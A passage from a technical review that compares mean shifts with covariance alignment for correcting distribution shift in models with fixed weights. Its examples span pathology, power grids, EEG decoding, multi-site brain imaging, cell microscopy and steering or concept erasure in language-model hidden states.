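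ISR-Cov's lead on ERM networks is not clear evidence that using second moments helps, because the algorithms removed different numbers of directions. With two environments, ISR-Mean could find only one shortcut direction, while ISR-Cov could find many, and Wang and colleagues tuned the number. If an ERM network spreads gender over several directions of its features, removing more of them would help regardless of how they were found. Limiting ISR-Cov to one direction would test this. ISR-Mean could also find a second direction if it used the means of both classes.

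The order reversed on features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, where ISR-Mean did better than ISR-Cov. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear head to CLIP's features for Waterbirds without training the network further, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised this to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov reached only 55.8%. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 90.3% with ISR-Mean and barely changed with ISR-Cov. With reweighting, ISR-Mean still did better, but the gap narrowed to 85.1% against 83.3%.

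A possible explanation is that CLIP represents "water" and "land" mostly as a shift along one direction, because it learned from captions that often mention places. The mean along that direction would then differ greatly between environments and the variance very little, so ISR-Mean would work well and ISR-Cov would not. ISR-Cov may also have been affected by noise, because if it compared waterbirds across backgrounds, one of its two covariance matrices came from only 56 images. No experiment separates these explanations, and nobody measured the mean and variance of the CLIP features along the background direction.

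Other details can matter as much as the choice of moment. Chen and colleagues (2025) also applied ISR-Mean to CLIP features of Waterbirds, using a network of the same size. An ordinary linear head on the resulting features reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%, about 13 points higher than the 71.8% that Wang and colleagues reported for what appears to be the same procedure.

Chen and colleagues then added their gradient and Hessian penalties to the training of this head. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.2% to 74.2% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the features came from a fine-tuned BERT, it rose from 68.8% to 69.7%. The CelebA run gives some evidence about the cause of the improvement, because the penalties were off for the first 4,000 training steps. Once they were on, worst-group accuracy rose as the Hessians of the two environments quickly became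 more similar. But both penalties started together, with a weight of 5,000 on the gradients and 100 on the Hessians, so either may have caused the rise.

Both algorithms need environment labels, but only for some of the training examples. With labels for a random 10% of the Waterbirds training images, ISR-Mean reached 73.4%, less than 3 points below its result with all the labels. ISR-Cov reached 80.9% with half of the labels. A developer could label the backgrounds of a few hundred images by hand and still get most of the benefit of ISR-Mean.

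### Correction at test time

Sometimes a developer receives a finished model without its training data, so the source moments are unknown. You, Lu and Huang (2025), in *Test-time Correlation Alignment*, estimate them from the test data. Their method, LinearTCA, works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the unlabelled test images and keep the features of those it classifies most confidently. These form a "pseudo-source".
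2. Find a matrix $W$ that gives the test features the covariance of the pseudo-source.
3. Transform every test feature vector and apply the original head.

With features as row vectors, the transformation is

$$\hat z=(z-\mu_t)\,W+\hat\mu_s,\qquad W^\top C_tW=\hat C_s,$$

where $\hat\mu_s$ and $\hat C_s$ are the mean and covariance of the pseudo-source. The method therefore aligns means as well as covariances, despite its name. It moves the target to the source, so the head needs no retraining.

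Whitening and recolouring gives one solution, $W=C_t^{-1/2}\hat C_s^{1/2}$. The closed form that You and colleagues print swaps the exponents. For a single feature with variance 4 in the test data and 1 in the pseudo-source, it would raise the variance to 16 instead of lowering it to 1. This error does not affect their experiments, because they found $W$ by gradient descent on the covariance difference. Since many matrices make the covariances match, the result may depend on where the descent starts.

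Batch-norm adaptation standardizes features at every normalization layer but ignores correlations, while LinearTCA corrects the full covariance, but only at the last layer. You et al. tested both methods with a ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, on six image datasets. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain pictures in different styles, and the other three contain photographs with added noise, blur or similar corruptions.

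| Dataset | Kind of shift | No correction | Batch-norm adaptation | LinearTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style | 81.8% | 82.7% | 83.6% |
| Office-Home | Style | 62.0% | 62.1% | 63.7% |
| DomainNet | Style | 39.1% | 37.9% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 50.8% | 73.7% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Corruption | 31.0% | 48.4% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 14.7% | 27.6% | 16.1% |

LinearTCA scored 1 to 3 points higher than batch-norm adaptation on changes of style, but 11 to 13 points lower on corruptions. For corruptions, where the network is corrected seems to matter more than which moments are aligned. Noise and blur change the simplest features in the early layers, and later layers may lose information that a linear map at the end cannot restore. The comparison does not prove this, because the two methods differ in several ways.

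You et al. also applied LinearTCA, which corrects the last layer's mean and covariance, on top of the strongest competing method for each dataset. This raised accuracy from 87.8% to 88.8% on PACS but only from 39.19% to 39.21% on ImageNet-C, where the other method had already adapted the network to the corruptions.

The pseudo-source worked almost as well as the real one. When You and colleagues used the true source moments instead, accuracy rose by about half a point on PACS and by less than a point on Office-Home. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network added about one more point on PACS and even less on Office-Home. Selecting confident examples may also have an advantage over using the true source, because the implementation chooses them to match the class proportions of the test data, which should limit over-correction under label shift.

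LinearTCA also raised CLIP's accuracy, from 95.1% to 97.4% on PACS, from 80.3% to 83.8% on Office-Home and from 81.0% to 84.2% on VLCS. CLIP learned from captioned images rather than a labelled source dataset for these tasks, so the confident test images do not represent source data in the usual sense. The gain may come more from making uncertain images resemble confident ones, a form of self-training, than from undoing a shift between environments.

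The results in these tables use both the mean shift and the covariance correction, so they do not show what each contributes. The experiment that comes closest to separating them recorded accuracy while gradient descent adjusted $W$. Accuracy rose steadily as the covariance difference fell. The formula applies the mean shift for any $W$, so if the shift was in place from the start, the rise came from the covariance correction. But all the measurements come from a single optimization run, so anything else that improved steadily during the run would show the same relationship. Measuring accuracy with only the mean shift, by setting $W$ to the identity matrix, would separate the two contributions directly and requires no additional training.

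## Applied data: correcting finished models in hospitals, laboratories and power grids

A developer can apply a mean shift, a per-feature standardization and a full covariance correction to the same stored features and compare the results. Several applied studies have done this, and their results separate the effects of correcting the mean and the covariance more clearly than benchmark scores for CORAL do.

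### Grading tumours at another hospital

Lee and colleagues used two pathology models with fixed weights, UNI with 1,024 features and Virchow2 with 2,560. They graded tiles for the proteins HER2, Nectin-4 and TROP2. For each protein, they had tiles from two institutions and moved the classifier between them in both directions, which makes 12 settings.

In each setting they split the target's tiles roughly in half five times, keeping each patient's tiles together. They estimated the target's moments from one half, without using its grades, and measured performance on the other. The linear classifier was a logistic regression with settings chosen in advance. The scores are macro-F1, which weights the three grades equally, averaged over the six transfers for each model.

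| Correction | What it matches | UNI | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.566 | 0.530 |
| Mean shift | Means | 0.677 | 0.665 |
| Per-feature standardization | Means and variances | 0.686 | 0.677 |
| CORAL | Means and covariances | 0.605 | 0.637 |
| CORAL with shrinkage | Means and covariances, approximately | 0.617 | 0.641 |

The mean shift alone produced over 90% of the best gain for both models. CORAL also did better than no correction on average, but its gain was smaller than the mean shift's. With UNI, CORAL scored below the mean shift in all six transfers. The gap was widest for Nectin-4 from institution B to institution A, where CORAL scored 0.577 and the mean shift scored 0.752.

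Lee and colleagues suggest that unstable covariance estimates hurt CORAL, and the small gain from shrinkage fits that explanation. But sample size does not explain every transfer. CORAL scored higher than both simpler corrections in two settings, both with Virchow2. In one, TROP2 from B to A, it scored 0.732 against 0.687 for standardization, despite having only about 375 target tiles for 2,560 features. With the same tiles and UNI's 1,024 features, it scored lower, at 0.771 against 0.846. Correlations may have shifted enough in that Virchow2 transfer that even a poor covariance estimate helped. The 12 settings reuse the same images, so they are not 12 independent tests.

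The best results came from also correcting the images before they entered the network. Lee and colleagues cut each tile into small patches, rebuilt the patches from 64 principal components of the source images, and moved each component's mean and standard deviation towards the source's. Combined with per-feature standardization of the network's output, this reached 0.748 with UNI and 0.738 with Virchow2. With UNI, much of the benefit came from rebuilding the patches. Rebuilding and a mean shift gave 0.729, and correcting the components as well raised this only to 0.734. With Virchow2, correcting the components raised the score more, from 0.691 to 0.737.

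### Why a covariance matrix is hard to estimate

Lee and colleagues had only 375 to 750 target tiles to estimate the 524,800 distinct entries of UNI's covariance matrix, or the roughly 3.3 million of Virchow2's.

The simplest possible case shows how much worse this is than estimating a mean. Suppose $d$ Gaussian features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and $n$ examples are available. The expected squared errors are

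$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat\mu-\mu\rVert^2=\frac dn,\qquad \mathbb E\lVert\hat C-C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d(d+1)}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 features and 750 examples, the squared error is about 1.4 for the estimated mean and 1,400 for the estimated covariance. The error in the mean is negligible compared with the features' total variance of 1,024. The error in the covariance is larger than the true covariance matrix itself, whose squared entries also add up to 1,024.

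This error distorts the eigenvalues in a predictable way. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, the nonzero eigenvalues of the estimate spread out between

$$\big(1-\sqrt{d/n}\big)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\big(1+\sqrt{d/n}\big)^2,$$

which is 0.028 to 4.7 here, although every true eigenvalue is 1. At least 275 more eigenvalues are exactly zero, because 750 centred examples span at most 749 directions.

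Whitening divides each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so it would stretch some directions by a factor of 5.9 and shrink others to 0.46 of their size, though none needed changing. Even with ten times as many examples as features, the factors would range from 0.76 to 1.46.

Recolouring has a different weakness: it loses information when the target's covariance matrix is estimated from too few tiles. With 750 tiles, the recoloured source tiles do not vary in at least 275 of the 1,024 directions, so a head trained on them cannot use any information about the grade in those directions. Tiles from the same patient also resemble each other, so 750 tiles carry less information than 750 independent examples. Institution A's HER2 tiles come from only 15 patients, and only some of those patients are in the half used to estimate the moments.

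Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same average variance and no correlations:

$$\hat C_\rho=(1-\rho)\,\hat C+\rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat C)}{d}\,I.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the eigenvalues in the example lie between 0.5 and 2.9, and whitening scales the directions by factors of only 0.59 to 1.41. But shrinkage also halves every real covariance, so the correction removes only part of a genuine difference. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which Lee and colleagues used, estimates a suitable $\rho$ from the data.

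Low-rank correction, the other common remedy, adjusts only the few directions with the largest variance, which take fewer examples to estimate. It fails if the environments differ mainly in directions with little variance.

### Predicting the state of a power grid

Real data are usually easier than the example of uncorrelated features because most of their variance lies in a few directions. A study of power grids shows how much this helps and where it stops helping.

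Grid operators calculate voltages, phase angles and generator outputs from the demand at each point of the network. A neural network can approximate the numerical solver much faster, but its errors grow by a factor of ten or a hundred when a line fails, because the same demand then produces different voltages. Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, correct the network's predictions in three steps:

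1. Whiten the correct outputs for the intact grid and train a network to predict the whitened values.
2. After a line fails, run the numerical solver on a few hundred cases and compute the mean and covariance of its outputs.
3. Recolour the network's predictions with these new moments.

This approach aligns physical quantities rather than a learned representation. It also uses solved cases from the new grid as labelled target data, which makes its setting easier than that of Lee and colleagues.

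Jolotia and Pareek compared full whitening with versions that match only the means, or the means and each output's variance. They trained a separate network for each version. The table gives the average error, in ten-thousandths of the grid's standard unit, for a small grid with 60 outputs after its two busiest lines fail. Jolotia and Pareek solved 400 cases to estimate the moments.

| Moments taken from the new grid | Feedforward network | Transformer | Graph network |
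|---|---|---|---|
| None (whitening from the intact grid) | 155.4 | 155.4 | 160.0 |
| Means | 8.2 | 9.0 | 22.9 |
| Means and variances | 5.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Means and full covariance | 5.6 | 5.6 | 20.4 |

For the feedforward network, matching the means achieved 98% of the total reduction in error. Matching the variances removed more than a quarter of the remaining error, and matching the correlations removed another 5%. In the graph network, which makes a separate prediction for each grid point, matching the full covariance worked less well than matching the variances alone. Jolotia and Pareek suggest that 400 cases were too few to estimate the correlations between points. Correcting the third moment as well raised the feedforward network's error by 13% and the transformer's by 33%, apparently because the transformed outputs were harder to learn.

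Most of the variance of the 60 outputs lay in 12 to 15 directions. In a larger grid with 236 outputs, it lay in 15 to 20. The largest eigenvalues came within 5% of their final values after only 100 solved cases, but the small ones, which also mattered, took much longer to settle. On the larger grid, full whitening cut the error 8.3-fold with 400 cases and 17.2-fold with 1,600. On a grid with 600 outputs, it cut the error only 1.4-fold with 800 cases. It did no better with 2,000 cases, more than three times the number of outputs, but cut the error 6.0-fold with 4,000.

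The exact number of cases needed is uncertain because two of the paper's experiments on the largest grid have conflicting results. After the busiest line fails, the voltage error is 0.0009 with 800 cases in one experiment but 0.0004 with only 400 in the other.

### Shrinkage that fades as data arrive

A device that starts with no data from its user has to work before it has collected thousands of examples. *GALA* (Forest, Lioi and colleagues, 2026) makes the amount of shrinkage depend on how much data has arrived. The task is to identify, from a person's EEG, which of 200 known images they are looking at. A network with fixed weights turns each recording into 128 learned features, and the decoder picks the image whose own representation is closest. The learned features differ from person to person.

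After $t$ unlabelled recordings from a new person, the correction uses

$$\tilde\mu=\alpha_t\,\mu,\qquad \tilde C=\alpha_t(1-\rho)\,C+\big(1-\alpha_t(1-\rho)\big)\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C)}{d}\,I,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{t}{t+2d}.$$

With 128 features, $\alpha_t$ is 0.06 after one minute (15 recordings), so the features barely change. It rises to 0.54 after 20 minutes and 0.76 after 53 minutes.

Forest and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it:

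| Version | After 1 minute | After 20 minutes | After 53 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.1% | 28.4% | 27.9% |
| Full method | 37.2% | 59.1% | 67.3% |
| Without whitening | 37.4% | 55.7% | 60.8% |
| Without the gradual start | 10.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Without rotation | 36.2% | 39.1% | 39.0% |

Whitening made no difference at first but added 6.5 percentage points by the end. Because whitening also centres the features, this gain comes from correcting the mean and the covariance together. Relying fully on the new person's data from the start gave very poor results. Poor estimates of the mean and covariance may not be the only cause, because the gradual start also restrains the rotation.

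Most of the improvement came from the rotation. Matching the mean and covariance does not determine the rotation, so Forest and colleagues find it by fitting the cloud of brain recordings to the cloud of 200 images, a reference that many applications lack. The improvement also depends on a reasonably good decoder. On two other collections of brain recordings, where accuracy began below 10%, no correction changed it by more than 4 points.

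### Brain scans from many sites

Multi-site brain imaging gives stronger evidence that differences in covariance survive simpler corrections. The usual method there is ComBat, which researchers first developed for gene expression data. For person $j$ at site $i$, it models measurement $v$ as

$$y_{ijv}=a_v+x_{ij}^\top\beta_v+\gamma_{iv}+\delta_{iv}\,e_{ijv},$$

where $x_{ij}$ contains characteristics such as age, sex and diagnosis. ComBat removes the site's shift $\gamma_{iv}$ and scale $\delta_{iv}$ but keeps the effects of those characteristics. As *Site effects how-to and when* explains, it estimates the shifts and scales with a Bayesian method that pools information across measurements, which helps when sites are small.

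*Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* (Chen, Beer and colleagues, 2021) extends ComBat to covariances with a method called CovBat. CovBat first applies ComBat and sets aside the effects of age, sex and diagnosis. It then finds the principal components of the remaining variation across all sites, gives each site the same mean and variance along the leading components, and adds the effects back. This low-rank correction assumes that sites share the same principal directions and differ only in how much they vary along them.

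Both methods were tested on the thickness of the cerebral cortex in 62 regions, for 505 people scanned at 64 sites. These are anatomical measurements, not a learned representation. A full covariance matrix would have 1,953 distinct entries, and the largest site had only 23 people. CovBat instead adjusted 37 components, which covered 95% of the variation. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were then used to predict three things from the corrected data. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

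| What the random forest predicts | Uncorrected | ComBat | CovBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a Siemens scanner took the image | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sex | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The scanner could still be partly identified from the data after ComBat, but not after CovBat. Diagnosis hardly improved, however, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods on that task. A classifier can ignore information about the scanner that does not help it predict the disease.

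The drop from 0.66 to 0.46 may also not be due to covariances alone. ComBat's pooled estimates can leave small differences in mean, and CovBat removes them along the 37 components when it recentres each site. A standard test for differences in mean between scanner manufacturers gives p < 0.001 after ComBat and p = 1 after CovBat. That test also reacts to differences in covariance, so it cannot show whether differences in mean contributed to the drop, but recentring the components without rescaling them would.

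The simulations by Chen and colleagues isolate the covariance better. In one, the sites and a simulated disease affected only the covariance. ComBat had almost no effect, while CovBat made the site harder to detect and the disease easier to detect. Other simulations show that estimating too much can do harm. With 25 people per site and 48 or more measurements, CovBat could make sites easier to recognize than they were before correction. When the sites differed along only a few components, it worked best to correct enough components to cover about 90% of the variation with 100 people per site, and 95% with 250.

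Both methods used each person's recorded diagnosis, which preserves real differences between sites in how common the disease is. A clinic diagnosing a new patient does not have that information. *Mapping the structure and microstructure of the adolescent brain* lists both methods among the current options for large multi-site studies, along with RELIEF, which also removes site differences in mean and covariance.

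### Cells under the microscope

Laboratories that test drugs on cells can guard against unequal class proportions by using control wells, whose cells receive no active drug. Every batch contains these wells, and researchers can estimate the mean and covariance from them alone, so the estimates don't depend on which drugs the batch includes. They then apply the correction to all the wells, assuming that temperature, staining and similar conditions affect treated and untreated cells in the same way.

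In *Correcting Nuisance Variation using Wasserstein Distance* (2017), Tabak, Fan and colleagues tested this on cell images from ten batches. A network trained on ordinary photographs turned each cell into 192 features. As a baseline, they whitened all batches with one matrix, estimated from the pooled controls. They then added CORAL for each batch, again estimated from the controls. To judge the result, they checked for each drug treatment whether the other treatment with the most similar average features worked by the same biological mechanism.

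CORAL raised the share of correct matches from 96.1% to 97.1%. When the match also had to come from another batch, the share rose from 90.2% to 91.3%. The data contain 103 treatments, so each gain amounts to about one treatment. CORAL brought no clear gain on features that were designed by hand rather than learned.

CORAL did not make batches harder to identify either: logistic regression identified a control cell's batch 63.6% of the time before CORAL and 66.4% after it. This version of CORAL does not recentre the features, so logistic regression can still use the differences in mean. Tabak and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance to train a correction with both a matrix and a shift for each batch. This lowered batch detection to 43.2% and matched mechanisms at least as well as CORAL, with 97.1% overall and 93.5% across batches. Covariance alignment is a poor substitute for mean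 alignment, even when it helps a little with the task.

A much larger comparison, in *Building, benchmarking, and exploring perturbative maps of transcriptional and morphological data* (Celik, Hütter and colleagues, 2024), favours the covariance correction. It used images of cells in which researchers had switched off about 17,000 genes, one at a time. A network trained on cell images reduced each well to 128 features. One pipeline used the controls to centre and scale each feature within each batch. The other, called typical variation normalization, applied principal component analysis and scaling to all batches together, then CORAL to each batch.

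The second pipeline did better on every measure. With it, more genes had a consistent and detectable effect, and genes already known to work together more often had strongly related features. The advantage also appeared when Celik and colleagues rotated the features onto their principal components before applying either correction, and when they used features that another network had learned from gene activity. The pipelines differ in more than the CORAL step, so the result is stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for covariance alignment alone.

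Researchers now treat the correction as routine. *Improving Molecular-Morphology Contrastive Pretraining using Deep-Learning-based Morphology Profiles* (2026) applies CORAL to learned features of cell images from several laboratories, with one laboratory's controls as the reference. The paper describes this step as essential because the uncorrected features reflect the laboratory more than the effect of the compound. This compares CORAL only with no correction, and centring each laboratory's features on its own controls might have removed much of the same difference.

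## Language models: shifting the mean or reshaping the covariance of hidden states

A language model turns a text into hidden states, with one vector of activations per token at every layer. Texts can be grouped, for example into biographies of men and of women, tweets in two dialects, or toxic and harmless comments, and each group can be treated as an environment. A researcher can compute the mean and covariance of the hidden states in each group, then edit one group's states so that their mean, or both their mean and covariance, match the other's. Because the model's weights stay fixed, it is easy to compare the results of these two edits.

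### The smallest edit for each moment

Singh and colleagues edit the source group and leave the target group as it is. Suppose the edit is affine, $\hat z=Wz+b$. Equal means require $b=\mu_t-W\mu_s$, and the average squared distance that the states move is then

$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat z-z\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_t-\mu_s\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big((W-I)\,C_s\,(W-I)^\top\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $W$. The second is never negative and is zero when $W$ is the identity matrix, so the smallest edit is the plain shift by $\mu_t-\mu_s$ from the theory. Researchers were already steering models by adding such vectors to hidden states, and this result helped justify the practice. If the covariances must match too, $W$ has to change, and the best choice is the Gaussian map from the same theory.

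After a translation, texts can still cluster by group. Singh and colleagues compare the average squared distance between two source texts, which is $2\operatorname{tr}C_s$, with the average between a source text and a target text. The two averages differ by

$$\Big|\,\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}C_t-\operatorname{tr}C_s\,\Big|.$$

Mean matching removes the first term, and matching the covariances as well brings the whole expression to zero, whatever the distributions.

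This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the formula depends only on the total variances. Per-feature standardization would also bring it to zero. In the earlier example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the formula gives zero before any correction, yet with enough data at least 67% of points have their nearest neighbour in their own environment. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still reveal the group, and they also counted neighbours directly.

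### Biographies, tweets and toxic comments

Singh and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, on models much weaker than today's. The first task was to predict which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography found on the web. They moved the hidden states of men's biographies to match those of women's biographies, then trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. To identify which biographies were men's, they used a small network that recognized gender with 96.8% accuracy.

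The measure of bias is the gap in true-positive rates between women and men. For nurses, this is the difference between the shares of female and male nurses that the classifier recognizes as nurses. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over all professions.

| Model | Edit | Gap in true-positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.155 | 79.9% |
| BERT | Means | 0.141 | 79.7% |
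| BERT | Means and covariances | 0.093 | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | None | 0.168 | 67.6% |
| GPT-2 | Means | 0.094 | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | Means and covariances | 0.070 | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | None | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Means | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Means and covariances | 0.085 | 78.3% |

Matching both the mean and the covariance gave the smallest gap in every model and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The mean accounted for 76% of the total reduction in the gap with GPT-2, 23% with BERT and only 7% with Llama 2. The biographies and the task were the same across models, so the importance of the covariance depends on the model as well as on the data.

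The neighbour counts are consistent with this. After mean-and-covariance matching, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is close to chance. Mean matching alone left more clustering by gender.

The task in the second experiment was to predict whether tweets in African-American English and Standard American English were positive or negative. Singh and colleagues varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were linked in the data. Without an edit, the gap between dialects grew as the link became stronger. Each edit removed this dependence, and the two performed about equally well. With no link between dialect and sentiment, editing lowered accuracy only from 75.9% to 75.1%. When 95% of the tweets in African-American English were positive, accuracy after editing was 63.5%.

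In the third experiment, GPT-2 large continued each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times. At every step, if the last hidden state was closer to the mean of toxic comments, the edit moved it towards the harmless group. The probability of toxic output fell from 0.25 to 0.16 with mean matching and to 0.09 with mean-and-covariance matching. Perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. Further training on non-toxic text also lowered the probability to 0.09, with a perplexity of 30.3. The best competing method, DExperts, lowered it to 0.02 with a perplexity of 27.2, but it needs additional trained models.

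### Why covariance helped in some tasks

The design of the tweet experiment probably explains why mean matching was enough. Half of the tweets were in each dialect and half were positive, so if 95% of the tweets in one dialect were positive, only 5% were positive in the other. As in the theory of label shift, swapping these proportions changes the pooled mean but not the pooled covariance. The link the researchers introduced between dialect and sentiment was therefore a difference in means, which a translation can remove.

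The same reasoning explains the loss of accuracy. At 95%, the difference between the dialect means includes 90% of the distance between positive and negative tweets. Shifting one dialect's mean onto the other's therefore puts most of its negative tweets almost on top of the other dialect's positive ones, and the covariance step cannot undo this.

In the biographies, by contrast, the shares of men and women vary across 28 professions and do not mirror each other, so differences in the mix of professions can affect covariances as well as means. The true-positive rate also depends on the spread of the scores, because it measures how many exceed a threshold. Neither point explains why GPT-2 benefited so much from shifting the mean alone. A simple first check would be to compare the distance between the gender means with the distance between the covariances in each model.

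For toxic text, the way the model chooses words offers a possible explanation. It computes a score for each token from the last hidden state and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. If a toxic word's score is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average of its exponential is

$$\mathbb E[e^{s}]=e^{m+v/2}.$$

Lowering the variance from 4 to 1 divides this average by 4.5 without changing the mean score. Mean matching does not reduce these occasional high scores.

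Matching the covariance may have lowered toxicity more simply because it changes the hidden states more. It also reduced fluency more, so a larger shift along the mean difference might have lowered toxicity as much at the same perplexity. Comparing the two edits at equal perplexity would test this explanation.

### Erasing a concept from all groups

Steering moves one group of hidden states onto another, while concept erasure edits every group so that a predictor can no longer tell them apart. Singh and colleagues argue that erasure is a poor way to reduce toxicity, because a model that cannot distinguish toxic from harmless text may produce more toxic text.

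If the group of every text is known, the smallest erasure of mean differences shifts each group to the overall mean, as *LEACE* shows. Quadratic erasure also gives all groups the same covariance. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* derives the common covariance $S$ that requires the smallest total edit. If group $i$ has covariance $C_i$ and makes up a share $\pi_i$ of the data, $S$ satisfies

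$$S=\sum_i \pi_i\big(S^{1/2}C_iS^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

For two equally common groups with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the solution has variances of 0.8 and no correlation. The average squared distance moved per point is 0.4 when both groups move there, compared with 0.8 when one group moves all the way to the other.

That paper tested quadratic erasure on images and found it unreliable. *MANCE*, from July 2026, provides a broader test on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. It covers three concepts: gender in biographies, the safety of responses, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). After each edit, a small nonlinear network tried to recover the concept from a middle layer. The table gives the network's average accuracy.

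| Concept | Constant guess | After removing mean differences | After also removing leading covariance differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

Removing the mean differences left the network's accuracy 18.6 points above that of a constant guess on average, and adding the covariance step reduced this gap to 8.9 points. The covariance step removed almost all the remaining information about sycophancy, lowering accuracy in Mistral 7B from 92.0% to 55.1%, but it left most of the remaining information about gender.

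The covariance step in this test deletes the two directions in which the group covariances differ most. This is much cruder than matching the full covariance matrices, and it also discards useful information in those directions. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy at predicting professions dropped by 8.7 points. Deleting more directions did not help further on average and began to harm other tasks. The remaining gender effect could therefore come from smaller covariance differences or from higher moments.

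The network used to detect the concept was also fairly weak. It trained for at most 200 steps, and many of its scores exactly equal the majority share, as they would if it predicted the same label for every text. A stronger network might recover more. In a separate test in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, mean erasure lowered a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at recovering the concept only from 88.0% to 84.5%, where chance is 50%.

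### Using covariance to choose the translation

Covariances can also improve a mean shift without any attempt to match them. The difference between two group means includes everything that differs on average, such as topic or length, and a translation adds all of it to the model's hidden states. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, filter the translation first. For a target concept $t$, they compute

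$$A_t=S_t-\frac{r}{k-1}\sum_{c\ne t}S_c,$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts and $S_c$ is the second moment of concept $c$ around the average of all concept means. The weight $r$ sets how strongly to penalize variation in the other concepts. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are directions in which the target varies and the others vary little. Xenos and colleagues keep the part of the mean difference that lies in these directions and discard the rest. The edit is still a fixed translation.

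To test the filter, they took about 90% of the examples for each of ten concepts from a single topic. The unfiltered translation then pointed largely towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. The filtered translation had a cosine similarity of 0.07 to the topic and scored 0.543. This is the label-shift problem with topics in place of classes, and here covariances helped to correct a contaminated mean.

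In the main comparison, the filtered translation beat six other ways of editing hidden states on all four benchmarks and with all three models. Part of this advantage depends on tuning. With the same default settings for every concept, the method did worse than the best alternative on personality traits with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt was still more effective on AxBench, the benchmark with the widest range of concepts.

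The comparison also provides some evidence about the effect of adjusting variances. Linear-AcT, one of the alternatives, fits a separate shift and scale for each feature, which is close to per-feature standardization. On personality traits, it scored higher than a plain mean shift with Llama 3.1 (82.9 against 75.2 out of 100) and Qwen3 (81.6 against 77.2), and about the same with Gemma 2. On emotions, it scored 9 to 27 points lower with all three models. Linear-AcT also edits several layers, while the mean shift edits only one, so these differences may not be due to the variances.

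### Groups that form several clusters

A group such as toxic comments may contain insults, threats and slurs, each in its own region of the representation space. A single mean and covariance describe such a group badly. Suppose a feature has variance 1 within each cluster, and the source clusters lie at −3 and 3 while the target clusters lie at −1 and 1. Both group means are 0, so matching the means changes nothing. Matching the variance multiplies the feature by 0.45. The overall variance is then correct, but the clusters lie at −1.34 and 1.34, and each has a variance of 0.2 instead of 1. Moving each source cluster by 2 towards the centre would match the target exactly.

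Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, turn this idea into a method:

1. Divide the hidden states of each group into $K$ clusters.
2. Match source clusters to target clusters so that the total squared distance between their means is small. A cluster may divide its weight among several partners.
3. Move each new hidden state by a weighted average of the differences between matched cluster means, with more weight on nearby source clusters.

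Each matched pair of clusters contributes only a difference in means, but together these shifts can change the group's covariance, because the covariance of a mixture depends partly on where its clusters lie. Computing the shifts also requires far fewer estimates than computing a full covariance matrix. With 4,096 features, ten cluster means contain about 41,000 numbers, while a covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries.

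Abdullaev and colleagues compared their method with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. Both methods edited the layers one after another. A language model judged the percentage of toxic continuations:

| Model | No edit | Linear-AcT | Cluster shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3% | 6.1% | 5.0% |

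The improvement is clearest for Llama 3. For Gemma 2, it is smaller than the variation between runs. The cluster shifts raised Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia slightly more than Linear-AcT did. It was 9.17 without an edit, 9.32 with Linear-AcT and 9.85 with cluster shifts. The method also worked on an image generator. In pairwise comparisons, 44 people preferred its pictures to those of Linear-AcT 79% of the time for a sketch style and 54% for a cyberpunk style.

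Giving each cluster its own feature variances brought no improvement. Abdullaev and colleagues suggest that each cluster, which contains only part of the group, had too little data to estimate them. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) uses a kernel instead of clusters to derive a different shift for each hidden state. With a linear kernel, this method reduces to the difference in means, as MMD does.

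### Aligning languages

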